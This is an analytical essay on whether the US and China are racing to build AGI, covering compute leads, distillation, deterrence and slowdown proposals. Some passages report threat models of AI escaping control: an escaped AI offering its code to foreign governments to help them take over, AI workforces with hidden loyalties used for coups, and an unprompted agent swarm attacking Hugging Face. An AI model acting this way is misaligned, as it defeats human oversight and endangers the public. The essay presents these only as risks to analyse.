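American technology companies benefit from the idea of a race with China, which is a reason to check their claims. But neither their interest nor the origin of the idea shows that it is false. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote before China's 2026 five-year plan mentioned AGI. As far as outsiders can tell, his argument still holds for the Chinese state, but it fits Alibaba's stated ambitions less well.

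### How quickly that could change

Some researchers have long thought that Westerners underestimate China's interest in AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes general AI as "a key strategic goal" of research in both countries. In an interview about another CSET publication, *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, CSET's William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang refer to "China's quest for artificial general intelligence" and count misunderstandings of the Chinese term for it among the myths. In a June 2026 working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson thinks the superpowers are already in a barely controlled AI race, and he sees another among the companies.

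ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that China's leaders have been committed to AI for at least a decade. The Skeptic replies that AI is one of many technologies they support, that they usually talk about uses such as industrial automation, and that there is no central project to build AGI. The Skeptic had the stronger case in 2025, and evidence since then has strengthened the Believer's case only slightly.

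But China's top leaders are now listening to people who want AGI. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed a Politburo study session that Xi chaired. Zheng thinks AGI will have to cope with physical surroundings and other people as well as process data. According to Qian, the five-year plan's wording about AI agents and robots closely follows how Chinese scientists were already describing the route to AGI.

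The government could also move fast if it changed its mind. Graylin says that Chinese AI companies mostly act on their own, but that the state can direct them when it sees a vital interest. It has already pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering limits on exports of China's most advanced models. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. Export limits would be a sign that Beijing had started to treat frontier models as strategic assets rather than products.

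Outsiders might not notice a change of policy at first. A government's public position can reveal very little, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American intelligence should watch how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in, and what the most important researchers are doing. It also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before, much as they once overestimated Soviet missiles.

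This kind of monitoring would reveal capabilities better than intentions. The same data centre can run chatbots for shoppers or train a much more dangerous model. Even Beijing may not know what its companies can do. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before they became famous in January 2025.

The race argument, though, depends less than it seems on whether Xi has decided to race. If American companies stopped tomorrow, DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably continue for their own reasons, without being ordered to, so the premise that a rival would build it is partly true. But this doesn't justify a sprint, which makes sense only against a rival that might reach something decisive first, and the Chinese state isn't obviously trying to.

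### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, Chinese state media treated it as a trick. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, quoted experts who thought that American companies asking for a slowdown and American officials refusing one were both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the companies wanted an excuse for huge investments that had not yet put them far enough ahead.

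Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, was more diplomatic. When asked about the slowdown debate, he warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development of AI.

Ma made the race argument from the other side. He assumed the Americans would carry on whatever they said, just as Vance assumes the Chinese would. He had some grounds for this, because Amodei's essay proposed tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation along with the slowdown. From Beijing, that could easily look like a plan to freeze the race while America was ahead.

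The *Global Times* report hardly discusses whether the dangers Amodei described are real. It shows what the Chinese government wants its public and foreigners to hear, though officials may think differently in private. But the distrust was at least partly sincere. At the Shanghai conference two months earlier, Chinese participants told Graylin and colleagues that they were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

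### Has American policy pushed China to compete?

China's ambitions are older than the American policies that critics blame for them. The government set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014 and published its AI plan in 2017, five years before the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips. American technology may have mattered more than American policy at that stage. The 2017 plan came two months after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best Go player, Ke Jie, in China. Zeng describes a similar reaction to ChatGPT, whose success made people in China anxious about falling behind.

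The chip controls then gave China's government a much stronger reason to hurry. Chinese AI companies had usually preferred Nvidia's chips, so Chinese chipmakers struggled to find customers. Once Washington restricted those chips, the companies had to consider Huawei's. Graylin argues that this has clearly sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, though he admits that the controls have limited Chinese companies in the short term. The United States could therefore gain a few years now and lose some of its influence later.

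The controls may even have steered Chinese labs away from the kind of race Americans fear. Qian thinks the shortage of computing power encouraged Chinese scientists to favour theories in which AGI comes from robots and factories, where China is strong, rather than from ever larger data centres. If that is right, their preference could fade as Chinese chips improve. According to projections in Congress, China will make a chip as good as the H200 by 2028.

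There is less evidence that American talk of a race has changed China's plans. Rendall and colleagues, like Werner, worry that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. So far the Chinese government has responded more visibly to American products and chip controls than to American speeches. Americans have been telling China's leaders for years that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world, but as far as outsiders know, those leaders haven't ordered a crash programme to build it.

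## Would the country that got there first gain a lasting advantage?

China's leaders might be wrong to ignore the warning that superintelligence will decide who rules the world. Advocates of racing can explain how a small lead in AI could become power over other countries. Their explanation has four steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and each generation builds the next one faster.
2. A lead of a few months becomes a wide gap in capability before rivals can close it.
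3. The leading country uses its AI to make discoveries and grow its economy much faster than anyone else.
4. It turns those gains into military power that no rival can resist, even one with nuclear weapons.

A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, usually requires all four, but a country may be able to skip the economic step. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers both a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems and the slower route through economic growth.

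### AI that does AI research

AI already helps people do AI research, but the advocates are thinking of AI doing that research entirely by itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion". In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

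AI research can keep accelerating only if it keeps producing large enough improvements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that adding computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller improvements. AI researchers might compensate by finding more efficient algorithms, but those could also become harder to find, and nobody knows how soon that would happen.

If progress does speed up sharply, a short lead matters much more. Suppose two countries are on the same path, one of them $L$ months behind the other, and AI capability on some measure doubles every $d$ months. The leader's AI is then more capable by a factor of

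$$2^{L/d}$$

If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Hendrycks and Khoja give roughly this reply to critics who say that American and Chinese AI are too close for either country to dominate. The two may be close today, but the gap could widen very quickly.

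In this example, though, the follower is still only six months behind. When progress slows down, as it must eventually, the follower will catch up within six months unless the leader has already made its lead permanent. One way to do that, Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, would be to use the better AI to interfere with the rival's AI development. The leader would have to do this, or build its new weapons, before the follower caught up.

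### Theft and imitation

The gap might never get wide enough for one country to dominate another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through many small levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29.

A rival that can't build a model can still steal it by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. AI companies' cybersecurity is at about level two or three on a widely used five-level scale, and only level five would keep out a powerful government that had made the theft a top priority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a company is very unlikely to reach even level four within a few months. Distillation gives a rival less than the model itself, but it doesn't require breaking in.

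But a country that stole a model would still need the chips to run it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

The leader could also improve its security, but Hendrycks and Khoja think that defending properly against theft and sabotage would take so much time and effort that a country would become much less competitive. A company that cares most about speed may therefore be one of the easiest to steal from.

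### Factories, electricity and diffusion

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant model can't build anything without factories. If AGI discovered how to make swarms of drones work together extremely well, people would still have to build the factories, organise production and make thousands of small decisions, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. The people involved want different things and don't share everything they know. Fearon suspects that the most important military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. A country's ability to do that probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

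Some people in Silicon Valley expect AI to remove these obstacles. Someone at a San Francisco party told Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, that nobody needed to worry about the future of manufacturing, "because AI will solve it for us". In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang argues that the United States needs to expand its electricity supply, revive its manufacturing, and have companies and workers who know how to use AI. Otherwise, he thinks, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main limit.

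Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity across a whole economy only after many industries have adopted them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought new machine tools into one industry after another. In the 1980s Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers in the United States.

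If AI follows this pattern, the country that invents AGI could still fall behind one that uses it better. China's AI Plus campaign, which sets adoption targets, fits Ding's theory better than an American sprint to AGI does. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so his theory doesn't predict a Chinese victory either.

Ding and Dafoe have applied the same idea to armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite them as arguing that the history of general-purpose technologies makes it unlikely that any country can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Electricity, for example, changed warfare over decades.

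An advocate of racing can reply that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, whereas an AI that can do a skilled job can be adopted without first training a generation of engineers. That reply is convincing for software and office work, but less so for factories and power lines, because robots have improved more slowly than software.

### Nuclear weapons

Even a country that managed all this would have trouble dominating a rival with nuclear weapons. Fearon cites North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Now the United States can't safely invade it, because North Korea could destroy cities in return. Fearon concludes that economic growth, however fast, doesn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed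 state.

To escape this problem, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

Even if the attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon, the chance that at least one survived would be nearly one in five. Nobody could rehearse such an attack at full scale, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

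The calculation underestimates an attacker's chances if the attacker can disable many weapons at once by hacking the system that commands them. Fearon responds that governments can cut these systems off from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't guarantee a lasting advantage, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. It could smuggle small ones into its rival's cities in advance, or hide them on the seabed. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also relays a suggestion that if AI could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior,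 Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with much better AI could keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and they put less weight on any particular weapon. "Superintelligence Strategy", which Hendrycks wrote with Schmidt and Wang, suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless against it as the Aztecs were against the Spanish. But the Spanish also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

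Fearon thinks it's hard to discuss policy sensibly if people can imagine superintelligence doing anything that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it's hard to imagine. They say people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

If one country's AI is only somewhat ahead of its rivals', Fearon has the better argument, because his countermeasures are cheap compared with the attacks they would defeat. His argument is less reliable if progress is so sudden that nobody has time to deploy them. Nobody can rule that out, but the attacker would also need time to build its new weapons.

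Fearon accepts that AI could still help a country take territory in a conventional war, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that the technology will favour the defender once both sides have it, since attacking troops have to cross open ground.

### When rivals believe in a decisive advantage

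A country might start a war over an advantage that its rival could never gain. The political scientist Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection, emphasises that peace depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Governments had decades to learn to manage nuclear deterrence, but he expects AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

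The Lowy Institute essay on the "suicide region" describes another kind of pre-emption, in which a government deploys an unfinished AGI to stop its rival from deploying one first.

Some researchers also doubt that anyone would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the two superpowers going to war over apparently harmless data centres, and think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

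Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In her chapter, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race could make the world more stable. That openness may be hard to achieve, because racing gives each side a reason to hide its best ideas.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and deterrence by sabotage

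Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that fear of a rival's superintelligence can prevent a race. They expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

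The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Companies can't easily put modern data centres underground because they are large and give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, agree on steps short of war, and eventually let each other inspect their data centres. If this worked, racing for a decisive advantage would be pointless, because rivals would stop the leader before it got there.

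Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is

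$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

These are personal guesses, but they show how a plausible story can be unlikely as a whole.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack. A country could expand its AI programme so gradually that no single step seemed to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line, and that vague threats can work. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test that threat.

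In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questions whether the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. He argues that deterrence has to leave a country worse off for acting than for holding back, but a country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Abecassis also worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years, and that a country that kept going would have to spend heavily on defending itself and would face worse attacks.

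Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, fear that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from any race to superintelligence and that their proposals would reduce it. That is plausible if governments adopt the inspections and the agreed steps, but threats alone might make leaders quicker to attack.

The plan also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that its supporters might not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since that would make sabotage harder. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, and advocates of an American lead want to prevent theft.

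### What the winner would do

If some country did gain a decisive advantage, many Americans would want it to be the United States. The moral argument for this, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it out, is that liberal democracies are less likely to misuse such power and might leave other countries alone or help them become democracies. China's treatment of Xinjiang is a strong reason not to want its government to have that power.

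The United States has had something like this advantage before. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union. This is some evidence of restraint, but the United States had few bombs for much of that time and feared that the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, so it could never have dominated the Soviet Union easily.

China would be unwise to rely on American restraint. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change, and that nobody could enforce its promises once it had a decisive advantage. In theory, the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without the same rule, but he doubts that it would accept such strict limits. He does think America might decide that crushing China wasn't worth it, because it would lose trade and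 might still face some surviving nuclear weapons.

Americans would also have reason to worry. Fearon argues that no system of accountability could be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with nearly unlimited power. He cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal only to that person. The loyalty could be hidden, and the workforce might control armies of robots and drones. Private companies build the leading American models, so the person who seized power might be a chief executive.

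If the lead is modest, the United States is still the safer country to have it. Its courts, elections and press can constrain a president in ways that nothing in China constrains Xi, and strong foreign rivals would limit what either country could do. A decisive lead would remove that foreign check and might let whoever held it remove the domestic ones too. The argument for a democratic lead therefore weakens as the lead grows.

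### If nobody controls the AI

Whether the United States or China wins matters only if the winner can control what it has built. Automated AI research is supposed to create the decisive lead, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it also raises the risk of losing control, because AI would design its own successors with very little human oversight. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

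An AI that escaped could also end its builder's monopoly. Lukas Gloor, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that such an AI might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them take over the world.

Keeping the first superintelligence under control wouldn't make the winner permanently safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that later, more powerful systems could still escape control. Competition could also lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI, even if each system did what its users wanted.

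Delaney compares the options by multiplying the chance of keeping AI under control by the value of the future that would follow. Suppose that chance is 50 percent if the United States races and 80 percent if it slows down together with China. Leaving aside the risk of war, racing would be the better choice only if a future dominated by the United States were worth more than 1.6 times as much as one shared with China.

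## Would slowing down in the United States hand the lead to China?

Delaney compares racing with a joint slowdown, but much of the American debate is about the United States slowing down alone. Opponents usually expect Chinese companies to keep their pace and overtake American ones. Whether they are right depends on how far behind China is, how much of the lead a slowdown would use up, and how much of China's progress comes from following the United States.

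### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, partly because each company releases models weeks or months apart, so China can look much closer right after a major Chinese release.

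Some estimates are shorter, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found leading Chinese models comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the estimated gap was six to ten months. Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these estimates probably differ from Epoch AI's more because of the tests and dates chosen than because of the focus on open-weight models. An average since 2023 includes the early period when China was further behind.

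Stanford's AI Index gave a much more dramatic figure. In March 2026, the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart, The Next Web (2026) reported. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464. Arena's scores work much like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. We can infer very little from this about how many months separate the two, because two models can answer everyday questions about equally well even when one is far better at a programming job that takes all day.

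The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that these estimates normally measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long China will take to reach today's frontier, which depends partly on how many chips China will have.

Published estimates also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In a late 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, for a total of about nine months. The two months are the writer's personal estimate.

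The American lead looked much smaller after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within hours, K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, said the latest developments showed that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation. But one leaderboard doesn't show that China had caught up overall. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that American models were still better after K3. By late 2026, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Some of that gap is due to tests Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse.

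K3 also relied partly on American hardware. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's GB300 chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk describes all the ways Chinese companies gain from American work as "drafting", the cycling term for riding close behind another rider, where there is less wind and keeping up takes much less effort. The best known is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Many developers ordinarily do this with their own models, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains. The dispute is about companies that train on a competitor's outputs without permission.

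Distillation lets a follower skip much of the most expensive part of developing a model. American companies now use more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower can train on the successful answers instead. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, but Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

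Followers also save money in less controversial ways. American companies pay high prices for new training data and simulated tasks for models to practise on, and a few months later the sellers often offer the same products to others for much less. Ideas spread too, and according to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

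The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has the most useful estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs, and ChinaTalk bases its analysis on it. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens it slightly more.

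The evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is limited. The institute relied partly on DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, and other researchers' estimates vary widely. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, but finds that the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects and that most distillation is just a way of cleaning up existing data.

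If distillation helps Chinese labs less than the institute thinks, there must be another reason China is only about seven months behind with so few chips. Chinese labs might be better at using limited computing power. ChinaTalk doubts this, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. Extra computing power might also matter less than the institute assumes, and then the United States would lose less by giving some of it up.

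American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning helps less with programming, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses.

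Copying has a limit, because a company can't copy a model that nobody has built yet. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase of his remarks, which said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance get ahead. So if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would find it harder to gain ground as they caught up.

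### The cost of using less compute

One way to slow down is to limit how much computing power American labs use to develop new models. This costs less of the lead than people might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A rough formula shows the effect. Let $L$ be the American lead in months, $R$ the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and $D$ the number of months that China gains from drafting. Then

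$$L = 3.25 \log_2 R - D$$

The 3.25 comes from the Institute for Progress estimate. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25. With $D$ at 6.5, the lead today is also 6.5 months.

Halving American compute removes one doubling, so it shortens the lead by 3.25 months if China gains as much from drafting as before. But drafting would probably help China less if there were fewer new American models to learn from. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that drafting always halves the lead that compute alone would give.

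| American compute | Ratio to China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting stays worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

On these figures, American labs could give up half their compute and stay ahead. If they gave up three quarters, they would stay ahead only if China gained less from drafting behind them, which would surely happen by the time China had nearly caught up. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute would erase much of the lead but probably not all of it.

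If halving compute shortens the American lead by only 3.25 months, it also delays the American frontier by only 3.25 months, which is less encouraging for people who want more time. Delaying the frontier by a year would mean cutting compute to about a thirteenth of its current level, which would use up nearly all of the American advantage.

The 3.25-month figure could easily be wrong. Fist and colleagues, who also work at the Institute for Progress, put the compute advantage at only about tenfold. They think raising it to well over a hundredfold would add "several months" to the lead, whereas the formula gives about eleven. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, expects a fivefold advantage to produce a lead of three to six months, partly because each country's chips are spread among many companies. If a doubling adds less than 3.25 months, cutting compute shortens the lead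 by less, but it also gains less time.

It also matters what happens to the chips that American labs stop using. If American labs have 16 units of compute and Chinese companies have one, halving the American amount frees eight. If Chinese companies got just one of those eight, they would double their own supply, and the American lead from compute alone would fall to 6.5 months. If they got all eight, they would have nine units to the American labs' eight. A limit on American labs therefore works much better if the chips stay under American control. Fist and colleagues suggest moving compute from the riskiest research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI, which would keep the chips under American control.

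### Holding models back before release

Regulators could also require companies to test new models for longer before selling them. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because companies could keep building better models in the meantime.

If American labs held every new model for an extra six months and Chinese labs carried on at full speed, the best model on sale in China would be only about a month behind the best one on sale in America. The best American model in existence would still be nine months ahead, counting the two months for unreleased models. But Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because they would have to wait six months longer to distil each new American model. The gap between the best models in existence might therefore grow even as the gap between those on sale shrank.

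Politicians would mostly see the public gap. If one Chinese model topping a coding leaderboard was enough for Sacks to warn against regulation, a one-month gap would make a testing law hard to defend. American companies would also lose sales, although according to ChinaTalk, those customers wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies instead.

Longer testing does nothing about dangers that arise inside a company before release, such as those from an unreleased model that helps build its successor.

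### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these estimates rely on the past relationship between compute and progress, which could change if AI took over AI research. Suppose that automated research triples the speed of progress and American labs agree not to use it. Seven months later, a Chinese lab reaches the same capability and does use it. It then makes three months of progress every month while the Americans make one, so it catches up in three and a half months.

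The premise that restraint at home gives up the lead is strongest for automated research. Giving up some compute sets the United States back by a fixed number of months, but if it leaves automated research to a rival, it could fall further behind every month.

A Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the compute might not get the same speed-up, though, and once it caught up it would no longer have a leader to follow. American labs could resume automated research if they saw China closing the gap, but they might have only weeks to notice.

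It is uncertain whether such a speed-up has begun. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. Fist and colleagues found the evidence mixed in August. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. Fist and colleagues add that even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

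### How chip controls change the room to slow down

In the formula above, halving American compute or doubling China's shortens the United States' lead by 3.25 months. A government that made American labs work with half their chips might make AI safer. Selling China enough chips to double what it has would bring in money for chipmakers and perhaps keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

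The United States and its allies could have a much larger advantage over China in AI computing power than they do. They produce 50 to 100 times as much as China, but Fist and colleagues think they have access to only about ten times as much, because China can use American and allied chips. China gets some through approved sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200, and others through smugglers. Factories in allied countries may also make chips for companies secretly buying for China.

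Most of the foreign chips that Chinese companies use stay outside China, where the companies rent them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried the training data because sending it over the internet might have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. In 2026, Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

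The approved H200 sales have reduced the American lead less than they might have, because Beijing told its companies to hold off buying. That restraint is a poor basis for American policy, since Beijing could end it whenever it wanted the chips more than it wanted to protect its own chipmakers. Sacks defended fast development by saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", but he also pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. By his reasoning, selling China enough chips to double its compute would be as serious as passing a law that halved American compute.

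Enforcing export controls can help limit China's access to advanced chips. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres may be having a similar effect. Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed some releases because it had less access to advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the rule and the new defences against distillation could together widen the gap to nine months.

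Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which depends on tighter controls and less distillation. Fist and colleagues think the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Both estimates are optimistic and come from people who want these policies, and both assume that China can't quickly find other chips or steal the models. Chip controls aren't the only reason Chinese labs are short of compute. Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House committee on China, also cited their limited money.

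### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn from them what could go wrong with dangerous ones. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was starting to build its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

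He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, and that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. As a last step, he proposed seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei thinks the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. If they slow by more than the lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A lead of seven to nine months is too short for that, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well.

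Amodei's limit may be too strict for ordinary progress, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat. But it may be too generous once AI research is automated, because a rival that didn't slow down could then close a seven-month gap in much less than seven months.

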